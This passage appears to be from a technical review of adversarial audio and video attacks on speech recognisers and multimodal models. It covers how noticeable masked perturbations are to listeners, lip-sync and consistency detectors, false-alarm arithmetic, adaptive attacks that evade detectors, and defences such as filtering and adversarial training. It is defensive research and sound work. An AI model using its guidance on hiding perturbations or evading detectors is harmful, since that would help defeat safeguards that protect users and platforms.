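| Tolerance | Word error rate | SNR | POLQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 134% | 8.5 dB | 2.58 |
| 20 dB | 23% | 12.9 dB | 3.14 |
| 40 dB | 23% | 10.4 dB | 2.96 |

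With no tolerance, the attack failed completely. A tolerance of 20 dB was enough to make it work, and another 20 dB brought no further gain. The strictly masked noise was also the loudest and had the worst POLQA score, possibly because the attack could add noise only where it had little effect on the model, and so needed more of it. But POLQA is a computed score, and listeners might have ranked the three versions differently.

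Without any limits, the attack on another model worked almost perfectly, with a word error rate of 2%, but the noise had about twice the energy of the recording and was clearly audible.

### Listening tests with speech

Qin and colleagues' 2019 study is still one of the most informative because it used three different listening tests to evaluate the same kinds of attack. They altered audiobook recordings so that a speech recogniser would transcribe a sentence of their choice. The masked attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings. They compared it with an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, which limits only the perturbation's amplitude and also succeeded on every recording chosen for the listening tests.

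They recruited 80 people online and asked them to wear headphones. Each person took one of the three tests and could replay the clips. The "clean" column gives the results for unaltered recordings.

| Test | Clean | Unmasked attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Heard a difference from the original | 15% | 76% | 24% |
| Picked the original out of a pair | – | 82% | 66% |

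When people heard a clip by itself, masking removed most of the difference between altered and clean recordings, and the remaining four-point difference was not statistically significant. The noise was easier to detect when listeners compared the two versions directly. Their 66% score in the last test is what would result if they heard the difference in about a third of the pairs and guessed in the rest. Practice helped slightly, with results about 3% better in the second half of the session. The noise was therefore hard to notice, but some listeners could hear it.

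*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) gives the clearest example of louder noise that people notice less. The 25 listeners were colleagues and friends. About two-thirds used headphones and the rest used loudspeakers. Each listener judged two clips of every kind, so most of the percentages below come from about 50 answers.

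| Attack | SNR | Judged clean | Judged identical to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82% | 90% |
| Unmasked | 22.7 dB | 14% | 0% |
| Masked | 7.1 dB | 36% | 44% |
| Unmasked, built for playback | 15.6 dB | 2% | – |
| Masked, built for playback | 3.6 dB | 6% | 0% |

The masked noise in the third row had about 37 times the energy of the unmasked noise in the second. Even so, listeners described the masked clip as clean more than twice as often, and almost always ranked it as the best-sounding of the four attacks. But they described it as clean only 36% of the time, compared with 82% for unaltered recordings. The survey displayed a small picture of each waveform, which might have helped listeners detect some of the noise.

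Masking was much less successful here than in Qin and colleagues' test. They first look for quiet noise that fools the recogniser and then push it below the threshold, because they found loud noise very hard to hide. Ettenhofer and colleagues do both at once, which may make the noise louder. The studies also used different recognisers and groups of listeners, so how the noise was computed may explain only part of the difference.

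Abdullah and colleagues compared their masked attack only with Carlini and Wagner's unmasked one. In each of six pairs, at least 83 of 100 listeners wearing headsets found the unmasked version noisier, and most of those listeners also called its noise at least slightly annoying. This suggests that masking reduces noise, but it does not show how often people would notice the noise that remains.

In *GhostWord* (2026), 20 people listened to 50 clips, each with one altered word, and tried to identify that word from three candidates or answer "none". They were right 42.4% of the time. Random choice among the four answers would give 25%, and with 1,000 answers the difference is clear, though the paper describes the result as only modestly above chance. If the listeners guessed at random whenever they didn't hear the change, they heard it in about 23% of cases. The altered word is a backdoor trigger,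 so the result is weak evidence about whether people notice computed noise.

In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), listeners compared altered clips with the originals and rated the sound quality, the words and the voice separately. One clearly audible attack, AudioShield, scored 2.63 for quality, 3.32 for the words and 1.66 for the voice. The paper reports that AudioShield almost prevented listeners from recognising the words. A single question about noise could miss the damage to both the words and the voice. According to the paper, its own attack preserves the original content better because it adds masked noise to the recording.

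### The price of surviving playback

An attack that has to work through a loudspeaker is much harder to hide. Qin and colleagues computed a second set of perturbations that had to keep working after a simulator added the echo of many rooms, then repeated the listening tests.

| Measure | Clean | Unmasked attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 6% | 100% | 83% |
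| Heard a difference from the original | – | 95% | 71% |
| Picked the original out of a pair | – | 97% | 89% |
| Attack success in simulated rooms | – | 63% | 50% |

Masking still helped, but listeners now heard noise in most of the masked clips, and the attack succeeded about a fifth less often. The earlier masked attack, which listeners rarely noticed, never worked in the simulated rooms. Even with unaltered speech, the recogniser transcribed only 31% of sentences there without a mistake.

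The result for clean clips fell from 19% in the first study to 6% in the second. Qin and colleagues think the obviously noisy clips in the second study made the clean ones easier to recognise. The percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, but this effect is far too small to explain the rise from 23% to 83% for masked attacks.

Noise that was below the masking threshold before playback mostly stays below it despite the room's echo, because the room changes the original sound and the noise in roughly the same way. Noise made to work in many different rooms is easier to hear because it has to be stronger.

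Ettenhofer and colleagues found that masking could help an attack in simulated rooms. Their masked attack for playback came closer to the target sentence than the unmasked one, with an average word error rate of 26% instead of 37%. It used 16 times as much energy, which the masking threshold allows but an ordinary limit discourages. Listeners ranked the masked version as better-sounding, but judged almost none of the clips from either attack to be clean.

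Neither attack was shown to work well in a real room. With the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone in a small office, none of the attacks in the main test produced the full target sentence. A version computed for rooms with similar echo to the office succeeded in 8.4% of attempts. Simulated rooms may leave out important changes to the sound, such as those that the loudspeaker and microphone make. Qin and colleagues did not test their attack in a real room.

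An earlier attack, described in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), worked over real loudspeakers, but only with phrases of two or three words. Its perturbations of music made a recogniser output the target phrase every time. According to Qin and colleagues, one of these perturbations was stronger than the music.

All of these playback results concern speech recognisers, and an attacker who uploads an edited video file avoids the problem entirely.

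### Do standard measures predict what people hear?

Liu and colleagues' 2025 music study suggests that common formulas are poor at predicting what listeners notice. A more accurate formula would reduce the need for listening tests. In the study, 200 volunteers judged 18,000 pairs, each with a ten-second music clip and an altered version. The alterations included broadband noise, noise in a single frequency band, and changes of pitch, speed or dynamic range.

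The table shows each measure's rank correlation with listeners' choices between two altered versions of a clip, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with listeners' choices |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | Energy of the original and of the change | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q | Outputs of a model of human hearing | 0.31 |
| Log-spectral distance | Energy at each frequency | 0.32 |
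| FAD with MERT | Features from a network trained on music | 0.44 |
| Liu and colleagues' own model | Features trained on altered music | 0.65 |

PEMO-Q did barely better than SNR, even though it imitates the ear. This is a reason to be cautious when researchers call an attack inaudible because a formula puts its noise below a masking threshold. However, both measures might do better on added noise alone, and the study did not include noise computed to fool a model.

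### Hiding a change in the picture

Vision has similar weaknesses. Fine detail such as grass or gravel hides noise that would be visible on a smooth wall. Fast movement also hides detail, unless the viewer's eyes follow the moving object. For a moment after a cut, people see less detail in the new scene. An attacker can use these effects by setting a different limit on the noise in each part of the frame.

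Suppose that half of a frame is sky and the other half foliage, and that viewers start to notice noise at 2/255 in the sky and 8/255 in the foliage. A single limit for the whole frame would have to be 2/255. Raising the noise to 8/255 in the foliage alone gives the perturbation 8.5 times as much energy and lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) from 42 to 33 dB, although viewers would see no more noise than before. PSNR, the standard measure, therefore gives a worse score for a change that people would not notice, as SNR does for sound.

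Another approach is to change very little of the video. *DUO* (Yao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) attacked systems that search for similar videos. Each clip had 16 frames and 602,112 colour values. One existing attack changed nearly all of these values by about 10 levels on the 0–255 scale. *DUO* changed about 2,800 values, all in four of the frames, by up to 30 levels. Search results for the altered clips matched those for the target video 56.4% on average, compared with 49.0% for the existing attack and 48.7% with no attack.

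A trade-off remains between effectiveness and how visible each dot is. Raising the limit per value from 15 to 50 levels increased the match from 51.6% to 57.9%, while the number of altered values changed little. Yao and colleagues measure stealth by counting the altered values and averaging the size of the change, which does not show what viewers would notice. A few strong dots on a plain background could be easier to see than faint noise over the whole frame. The dots would also be larger in practice, because one pixel in these 112-pixel-high frames corresponds to a block about ten pixels high in a high-definition video.

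Changing only some frames also risks visible flicker. At 25 frames per second, each frame lasts 40 milliseconds, which is long enough for a viewer to see a bright dot appear and vanish. Four altered frames in a row make the dot appear and vanish once, while four separate ones make it do so four times. The eye is especially sensitive to sudden changes, so spreading the altered frames out could make them more noticeable.

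Noise that changes in every frame can look normal if it is fine and random, because the eye partly averages it out and the rest resembles film grain or the noise of a camera in poor light. But noise computed for an attack often contains visible patterns, so it may not pass for grain. Flicker is much more obvious when large areas brighten and darken together.

### Audible but unremarkable

People can also hear a perturbation without suspecting that the clip was altered. In a survey of 200 people for *SirenAttack* (2019), 38.5% found the altered clips a little noisy, but only 4.5% thought the noise came from the clips. The others may have blamed their headphones or the room.

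The survey in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* is similarly informative because participants learned its purpose gradually. Each group of 25 people heard one clip three times. After the first time, they said whether they had heard anything abnormal, and were then told that the clip contained a hidden voice. Some people who heard an altered pop song thought that it sounded "highly compressed", a common fault in online music. Such comments were rarer for altered cello music, perhaps because noise is more exposed beside a solo instrument. For five of the six clips, only one or two people could pick out the target phrase from a list. The paper concludes that the changes sound like mere noise and are almost unnoticeable, but the comments support the first claim much better than the second.

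*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) tests only whether altered clips are plausible. It argues that online studies can't establish more than that because researchers can't control participants' equipment or hearing. This criticism also applies to Qin and colleagues' test. They asked people to wear headphones but couldn't check how good the headphones were or how quiet the room was, so listeners in a laboratory might have noticed more.

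Some attackers choose a change that has an innocent explanation. Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack makes its perturbation sound like the echo of a room. A listener may well hear the echo but has no reason to find it suspicious, since many genuine recordings have one. But the disguise has to suit the scene, and an echo would be odd in a video filmed in an open field.

People may also hear a voice without realising what it is for. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played hidden commands while 20 volunteers talked to a phone assistant. Neither the volunteers nor the people running the test knew when a command would come. The volunteers mostly missed one group of sounds and readily noticed another. With a third group, they often heard a voice but did not understand its purpose. These sounds were disguised speech rather than computed noise, and the volunteers all came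 from the researchers' own laboratory.

### Listening for noise and watching a video

Except for the volunteers with the phone assistant, the listeners in these studies only had to judge the sound, and most could replay it. Someone watching a video hears the soundtrack once, has no original to compare it with and is usually following the story. Of Qin and colleagues' three tests, the one with a single clip is closest to this situation, and masked noise was hardest to tell from a clean recording in that test.

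The gap probably widens when people are paying attention to something else, as the earlier experiments on inattentional deafness suggest. Noisy rooms and small loudspeakers probably widen it too. Videos also often contain music or street sounds, which hide noise better than the clean audiobook recordings in most of these tests.

Watching can also make a change easier to notice. Viewers use the picture to judge what they should hear, so a hiss may seem stranger when they can see an empty room. A faint change in the sound might attract attention if the picture flickers at the same moment. In the study of speaker detection described earlier, the five volunteers watched and listened to the altered clips at the same time. But they compared each one with a reference clip, so their results don't show what an ordinary viewer would notice.

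The speech clips in these tests are also shorter, lasting only seconds, while the WorldSense videos average 141 seconds. If a viewer had a 2% chance of noticing the noise in each five-second stretch, independent of the others, the chance of noticing it at least once in a video of average length would be about 43%. Many people who watch a whole video could therefore notice noise that almost everyone misses in a short test.

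## Can a detector catch what people miss?

A viewer following a story may overlook noise that runs through a whole video, but a program can check every moment of every clip, including whether the sound matches the picture. In a genuine recording of someone talking, the lips close for a "b" or a "p" just as the sound briefly drops. Noise that misleads a speech recogniser may also weaken this match.

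Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) built a detector on this idea in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*. As far as they knew, it was the first detector for models that recognise speech from the voice and lips together.

### From lip movements to an alarm

The detector uses a synchronisation network, the same kind of network that *SyncBreaker* used to score talking-head videos. One encoder processes short stretches of sound and another processes images of the mouth. Training brings the features of matching sounds and mouth images closer together and pushes apart those from different moments. The program measures the average distance between the two sets of features at each time offset, and usually calculates the confidence score as follows:

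confidence = median distance over all offsets − smallest distance

Suppose the distance is 12 at most offsets and 5 at the correct one, which gives a confidence of 7. Noise that disturbs the audio features makes the correct offset a worse match. If the smallest distance rises to 9 and the median stays at 12, the confidence falls to 3.

The detector flags every clip that scores below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more genuine clips, such as dubbed films. The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds.

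### Attack strength and detection

Ma and colleagues attacked one model that transcribes sentences and another that identifies which of 500 words is spoken in a television clip. The budgets for attacks on the word model ranged from 256 to 1,024 for the sound, apparently on the 16-bit scale that runs to 32,768, and from 4 to 16 brightness levels for the picture.

The first three columns of the table give their results. The last two are estimates for a threshold that flags 5% of genuine clips.

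| Attack | Result | AUC | Detected | Successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, smallest budgets | 38.27% of words correct | 0.83 | 38% | 38% |
| One step, largest budgets | 10.40% of words correct | 0.99 | 95% | 4% |
| Iterative | 0.07% of words correct | 0.77 | 27% | 73% |
| Target sentence, weakest | 2% exact matches | 0.83 | 38% | 1% |
| Target sentence, strongest | 77% exact matches | 0.90 | 57% | 33% |

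The estimated detection rates assume that the scores of genuine and attacked clips follow bell curves of equal width. In that case

detection rate = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate. The last column also assumes that detection is unrelated to whether the attack works, and counts every wrong word as a success. The noise that disturbs the recogniser most probably also disturbs the synchronisation network most, so the true figures in that column may be lower.

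On a graph of attack success against detector AUC, the best attacks are towards the top left, where success is high and AUC is low. For single words, the one-step attack causes 62% wrong answers at an AUC of 0.83 and 90% at 0.99. The iterative attack causes almost 100% wrong answers at an AUC of 0.77. It is both more successful and harder to detect, so it is the only one of these three points on the frontier. It reduces the model's accuracy to 0.07%, below the 0.2% expected from guessing among 500 words.

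The iterative attack may be harder to detect because it adds less noise overall. Its steps can partly cancel out, so many audio samples and pixels change by much less than the limit, while the one-step attack changes them by the full amount allowed.

The frontier is much steeper for target sentences, where success rises by 75 percentage points while the detector's AUC rises by only 0.07. For the one-step word attack, the share of wrong answers rises by 28 points and the AUC by 0.16. The two graphs measure different kinds of success on different models, so an evaluator should not merge them into one frontier.

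An attacker who has to get past the detector would therefore choose different budgets for the two attacks. With the one-step attack, small budgets already cause most of the possible errors, and by the estimates above, larger ones cut undetected successes from 38% to 4%. With target sentences, the weakest attack almost never works, so a stronger one is worth the higher risk of detection.

### Would people have heard the noise?

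Readers can watch and listen to the sample clips that Ma and colleagues published for each combination of budgets. For a clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, as in the earlier examples, one-step noise would have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 16 dB at the smallest sound budget and 4 dB at the largest. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' test, unmasked noise was fainter, at 22.7 dB, and listeners still judged only 14% of the clips containing it to be clean. Most people listening carefully would therefore probably hear even the weakest one-step noise. A detector would still have the advantage of being able to check clips that nobody has time to listen to.

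Deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced a face or a voice, provide better evidence that detectors can catch what people miss. In *BabelFake* (2026), people rated videos from two face-swapping programs as real half of the time. Automatic detectors had average AUCs of 0.77 and 0.72 on videos from the same two programs. The detectors therefore found useful traces in videos that fooled many viewers, but at a 5% false-alarm rate, those AUCs would correspond to catching only about a quarter and a fifth of the fakes, respectively.

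A face swap leaves different traces from computed noise, so the result may not carry over to adversarial perturbations. A direct test would compare the detection rates of a detector and of human listeners on the same perturbed clips, at the same false-alarm rate. It would be most informative for masked noise, since Qin and colleagues' listeners found recordings containing it hard to tell from clean ones.

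### Clips without a talking face

A lip-based detector needs a visible speaker. To build a benchmark of mismatched sound and picture, *AVID* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided long online videos into about 79,000 segments. Of these, 42% had a visible speaker, 23% had speech but no visible speaker, and 35% had no speech. A lip-based detector therefore can't help with more than half of the segments, including many where an attacker could easily add a voice-over.

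Ordinary noise from traffic, music or a poor microphone may also disturb the audio features, and a detector that flags every clip with such noise would annoy people who film outdoors. To find out how much of the AUC comes from detecting adversarial noise rather than noise in general, an evaluator could add equally loud random noise to genuine clips and measure how often the detector flags them.

Newer systems measure the match between speech and lips in more detail, but they are built to catch deepfakes. *SAVe* (2026) includes a module that compares each moment of sound with the picture at the same moment and at neighbouring ones. It learns from genuine videos how the two should match, and flags clips in which the picture from the same moment no longer fits the sound clearly better than its neighbours do.

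The lips in a forged clip can move in time with the voice without matching its words. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) presents a detector that checks whether the mouth shapes fit what the voice says. The detector was right on 95.9% of clips in a test of simple forgeries that kept the speaker's own voice, and on 93.4% in a similar test with lips redrawn by the program Wav2Lip. Its overall accuracy fell from 95.8% to 82.8% on forgeries from a generator that it had not seen in training. The paper does not test added noise or compression, so a platform could not yet rely on the detector to catch adversarial perturbations.

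Checking whether a sound fits the scene would work on clips without a face. *MADBench* (2026) tests whether detectors can do this for environmental sounds. As a control, it swaps in a different video and measures how much the AUC changes. A detector whose AUC stays the same is probably reacting to the sound alone. Ready-made detectors and general multimodal models scored near chance. Classifiers built on pretrained audio-visual encoders did better, but the right video helped them only modestly.

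### Asking the model whether sound and picture agree

A multimodal language model could in principle check its own input. The AVID benchmark tests this by replacing or altering part of a soundtrack and leaving the picture unchanged. In one of its eight kinds of mismatch, a synthetic voice contradicts the scene, much like the misleading speech in Chen and Ghadiyaram's study. The benchmark includes only mismatches that human annotators could identify.

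On this benchmark, the models miss many mismatches that people can catch. On short clips, half of them altered, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 69.7% of the time. Qwen3-Omni was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, and fine-tuning it on the benchmark's training data raised its accuracy to 61.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% on full-length videos, but three-quarters of those contained a mismatch, so always reporting a mismatch would score 75%.

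A model's internal features may contain evidence of a mismatch even when its answers do not reflect it. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, asked models questions about film scenes and included a false detail, such as the wrong shirt colour, in some of the questions. One answer option was that the detail was wrong, and Qwen2.5-Omni chose it for 16.0% of false visual details and 0.6% of false audio details. A simple classifier using the model's internal features distinguished false from true details with 86.0% accuracy for vision and 75.6% for sound.

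Part of that accuracy comes from the wording of the questions, since a classifier that used only the text scored 73.4% and 71.4%. The internal features therefore add clear evidence for vision but only weak evidence for sound. Because the false details were in the questions, the experiment does not show whether the same features reveal a mismatch between the soundtrack and the picture.

Models that reject false details more often can also reject true ones. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 94.0% of false visual details but answered only about half of the ordinary questions correctly, partly because it chose the rejection options on those too. A platform that used such a model as a detector would get many false alarms.

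### Comparing answers from each stream

Another approach is to run a model on each input separately and then on both together. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, do this for images and text with a detector called FlowGuard. They look at the probabilities that the model assigns to the first token of its answer. Let Pₜ be those probabilities with the text alone, Pᵥ with the image alone, and Pₘ with both. FlowGuard calculates four quantities:

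Uᵥ = D(Pₘ ‖ Pₜ), Uₜ = D(Pₘ ‖ Pᵥ)

R = 1 − JSD(Pₜ, Pᵥ)

S = ½[H(Pₜ) + H(Pᵥ)] − H(Pₘ)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large if a single input would make the joint answer unlikely. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric measure of difference on a scale from 0 to 1, so R is high if the two inputs support the same answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. S is positive if combining the inputs makes the model more certain than it is, on average, with one input alone.

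In an invented example of the same calculation for sound and picture, a model has to say whether a clip shows a cat or a horse. It gives "cat" a probability of 90% from the picture alone and 80% from the original soundtrack, which contains a miaow, so the agreement R is 0.99. If an added voice says "horse" and the model now gives "cat" only 10% from the sound alone, R falls to 0.47. Suppose the model gives "horse" 80% from sound and picture together. This joint answer diverges by 1.97 bits from the picture-only answer and by 0.06 bits from the sound-only answer, so the sound has determined the result.

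A genuine clip of a cat with a horse neighing off screen could produce similar numbers. To deal with unusual but harmless inputs, FlowGuard learns what is normal from 10,000 ordinary pairs of images and questions, then flags inputs whose four values are outliers. It needs no examples of attacks. Yeon and colleagues found that a classifier trained on a known attack detected that attack well but failed on new ones, while their method kept an AUC of about 0.88 or more.

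FlowGuard reduced the success rate of unseen attacks from more than 90% to less than 15%, and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by less than 3%. These attacks mostly used images and text to elicit harmful answers. An attack on an audio-video model may only need to change a harmless-looking answer, such as the name of an instrument. The sound and picture also often differ in ordinary videos. The detector might therefore perform worse on audio-video clips.

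Nobody appears to have published detection rates at different perturbation strengths for a detector that compares sound and picture in a multimodal language model. Hussain et al. and Chen and Ghadiyaram both list consistency checks as future work. The 2019 curves are therefore still the clearest measurements of how attack strength affects this kind of detection, although they come from speech recognisers much simpler than current models.

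### Attackers who know about the detector

All the detection rates above could fall if attackers take the detector into account. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes between attackers who are unaware of the detector, those who know its type, and those who know all its parameters. An attacker with full knowledge can search for a perturbation that both misleads the model and gets a normal score from the detector. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors of adversarial images.

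The same thing happened to a detector for speech recognisers. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) proposed transcribing the first part of a recording alone and comparing the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two nearly match for genuine speech, but computed noise often stops working when the recording is cut short. The paper reported that this check resisted attackers who knew about it.

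Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested the detector and twelve other defences, and got around them all. They had noticed that the attack used in the detector's original test sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion, which suggested a fault in the attack. Their own attack produced the chosen phrase and evaded the detector on every recording. Evading the detector raised the median peak change from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, making the noise only 1 dB louder.

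Some detectors have held up better. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) describes a detector that tracks how an image's features change from layer to layer. Its detection rate fell from almost 100% to no lower than 85% when the attacks also targeted the detector. But the detector's designers also designed those attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues found that most of the thirteen defences they defeated had passed such tests by their own designers.

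The attacks in Ma, Petridis and Pantic's tables target only the speech recogniser, so the reported AUCs apply only to attackers who ignore the detector. The AUC of 0.99 for the strongest one-step attack could fall a long way if the attacker also optimised against the synchronisation score, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

How much evasion costs depends on how far the detector and the model rely on the same details of the clip. A simplified linear model makes this concrete. Let ρ be the correlation between the changes that mislead the model and those that lower the detector's score. If the attacker has a fixed amount of noise energy and must leave the detector's score unchanged, the remaining effect on the model is

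√(1 − ρ²) of the original effect

With no correlation, the attack keeps its full effect. With ρ at 0.5, it keeps 87%, and the attacker can restore the rest by making the noise about 1 dB louder. With ρ at 0.9, it keeps only 44%, and restoring the rest takes about 7 dB. Even a detector that shares many details with the model may therefore only slightly increase the noise an attacker needs.

A synchronisation check may be harder to evade than a check on the sound alone if the attacker can't alter the picture, because the altered sound must still match the original lips. An attacker who can edit the whole video file has more freedom because they can adjust both streams. Making an attack transfer to unknown models might also make it easier for a synchronisation check to detect. Zhang and colleagues' modality misalignment attack, for example, deliberately pushes the sound and picture features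 apart, which is the kind of change a consistency detector is designed to detect.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let p be the share of clips that contain an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

d · p ÷ [d · p + f · (1 − p)]

In the earlier example, 100 of a million uploads were attacks. If the false-alarm rate is 5% instead of 1%, a detector that catches 90 of the attacks also flags 49,995 genuine clips, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. The table shows how this share changes with the false-alarm rate and the frequency of attacks.

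| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Clips with an attack | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 47% |
| 90% | 5% | 1 in 10 | 67% |

In their AudioHijack study, Chen and colleagues found that a model's check of its own responses caught 28% of attacks with a 4% false-alarm rate. If one clip in 10,000 were an attack, only 0.07% of alarms would be real. Catching every attack would barely raise that share, but lowering the false-alarm rate could raise it substantially. The detector is also much more useful where attacks are common, for example on clips that users have already reported.

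Long videos raise the false-alarm rate further if the detector checks them piece by piece. Suppose it examines five-second stretches, wrongly flags 1% of them, and makes these errors independently. It would then flag about 25% of genuine videos of 141 seconds, the average length in WorldSense. Averaging the scores over the whole video avoids this, but it can hide an attack that lasts only a few seconds.

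Platforms often send flagged clips to human moderators, but a moderator who hears nothing wrong in a clip with well-masked noise may dismiss a correct alarm. A second automatic check would have to confirm the alarm instead. If two detectors each had a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and their errors were independent, both would flag 81 of the 100 attacks and about 2,500 genuine clips. About 3% of the joint alarms would then be real. The true share would probably be lower, because a noisy street or a badly dubbed voice could trigger both detectors.

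## Can a defence force an attack to be noticeable or fail?

A detector leaves the model as easy to mislead as before, so it helps only if someone acts on the alarm. Other defences change the model or process each clip before the model receives it. None of them can stop every attack, because an attacker who controls the soundtrack can always replace it with another. A defence can still be useful if anyone watching or listening would notice every attack that gets past it.

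Forcing an attack to be noticeable or fail is a useful aim for a robot or voice assistant with people nearby who could notice the attack, but it does little for a platform where software screens most uploads and nobody watches them.

### How much distortion an attacker needs

The natural measure of such a defence is the extra distortion an attacker needs to reach the same success rate. For noise in the soundtrack,

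gain = SNR needed without the defence − SNR needed with it

Most studies instead keep the budget fixed and report how far the success rate falls, which can make a small gain look large. Suppose a defence doubles every clip's safety margin in the earlier bark detector example. At ε = 0.0025, the success rate falls from 50% to 25%. The attacker can get back to 50% by doubling ε, which lowers the SNR from 26 to 20 dB. This 6 dB gain achieves the defence's aim only if people overlook the noise at 26 dB and notice it at 20 dB.

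The comparison is fair only if the attacker knows about the defence and the model still works on ordinary clips.

### Removing sound that people cannot hear

*Dompteur*, a 2021 defence by Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues for audio-only speech recognisers, aims to make attacks either noticeable or ineffective. Ordinary recognisers use sounds that people cannot hear, so an attacker can hide noise among them. *Dompteur* removes those sounds before recognition, which should force a working perturbation to be audible.

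The defence applies two filters. The first measures the level S of the recording in each short time window n and at each frequency k. A model of hearing from the MPEG-1 audio standard supplies a threshold H, below which people should hear nothing. The filter then deletes everything that does not exceed the threshold by a margin Φ:

keep S(n, k) only if S(n, k) > H(n, k) + Φ

When the margin Φ is 0 dB, the filter deletes only sounds that the hearing model classifies as inaudible. With larger margins, it also deletes faint but audible sounds. The second filter removes frequencies below 200 and above 7,000 hertz, which matter little for speech.

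Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a recogniser from scratch on filtered speech. When they filtered the input of an ordinary recogniser, its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, so it had relied partly on inaudible sound. The recogniser trained on filtered speech had an error rate of 6.10% with Φ at 0 and 7.83% with Φ at 14. The frequency filter alone lowered the rate to 5.55%.

In the next test, the attacker knew every detail of the defence and accounted for both filters when computing the noise. The noise could be as loud as necessary, and it had to make the recogniser transcribe each of 50 recordings as a chosen sentence. The table uses the quietest successful version of each attack. Segmental SNR averages the SNRs of successive 16-millisecond stretches, so noise in quiet moments counts for more than in ordinary SNR.

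| Recogniser | Successes out of 50 | Average segmental SNR of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, unmasked noise | 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Undefended, masked noise | 37 | 8.71 dB |
| Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.85 dB |
| Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 dB |
| Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 dB |
| Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 dB |
| Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

The study's headline gain of 24.33 dB is the difference between 8.71 and −15.62 dB, and the −15.62 dB figure comes from only two recordings. The gain is smaller when success rates are similar. With Φ at 3, the gain was about 5 dB, and the attack succeeded on all 50 recordings, as the unmasked attack did without the defence. With Φ at 6, the gain was 10.5 dB, but the attack failed on four recordings.

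The failures at larger margins are hard to interpret because, as Eisenhofer and colleagues point out, an attacker could always replace the recording with a spoken version of the target sentence. An attack with no loudness limit that fails on 48 of 50 recordings has therefore missed solutions that exist, possibly because the filter removes the gradient wherever it removes sound, so the optimiser gets no signal that louder noise there would help.

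The attacker who knew about the filters apparently did not try to mask the noise. A masked attack that ignored the filters never succeeded against the defence. But the first filter depends only on the total level at each frequency, so it lets through any noise that coincides with audible speech. An attack that combined masking with knowledge of the filters might be harder to hear than the ones in the table.

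The gain also depends on the recording. For music, the attack on the undefended recogniser succeeded on 45 of 50 clips at 23.26 dB. With Φ at 0, it succeeded on all 50 at 26.35 dB, so the defended recogniser was easier to attack. With Φ at 6, it succeeded on 45 clips at 16.03 dB, a gain of about 7 dB at the same success rate. Soundtracks often contain music, so results for speech alone could overstate how much such a filter would protect an audio-video model.

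In a MUSHRA listening test, 355 people recruited online rated sound quality. They heard two sets each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the original, a deliberately degraded version, a masked attack on the undefended recogniser, and attacks on the defended one with Φ at 0, 6 and 12. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose clips on which the attack at Φ = 12 had added the least noise, which made the test harder for their defence.

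A statistical model based mainly on which version people heard explained 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that the defence makes attacks clearly noticeable. That is plausible for noise with more energy than the speech. But the percentages also include ratings of the original and the degraded version, which listeners would rate differently in any case. Unlike ordinary viewers, the participants could also compare each clip with the original.

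### Training on altered clips

Adversarial training adds perturbations to the training clips and teaches the model to answer correctly anyway. With θ for the model's parameters, the aim is to

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over δₐ and δᵥ of L(M(xₐ + δₐ, xᵥ + δᵥ), y*)]

The part in brackets is the problem the attacker solves. The training program has to solve it again for every clip as the model changes, so with a ten-step attack, each update takes about eleven passes through the model instead of one.

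Zhang and colleagues reduced this computation for the audio-visual classifiers they had attacked. They divided each clip into segments, computed one perturbation from a random sample of frames in each segment, and copied it to the remaining frames. If computing time is proportional to the number of frames, sampling 20% of them would reduce eleven passes to the equivalent of about three. Sampling more frames made the classifiers somewhat more robust but took longer.

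They also vary the difficulty in cycles, because a model can learn to resist one attack and remain vulnerable to others. Each cycle starts with few attack steps and little random masking of the clip and the fusion layer, then increases all three. On one classifier, masking a constant 20% raised the share of attacks it resisted by 3.8 percentage points compared with ordinary adversarial training. Varying the amount smoothly added another 1.4 points.

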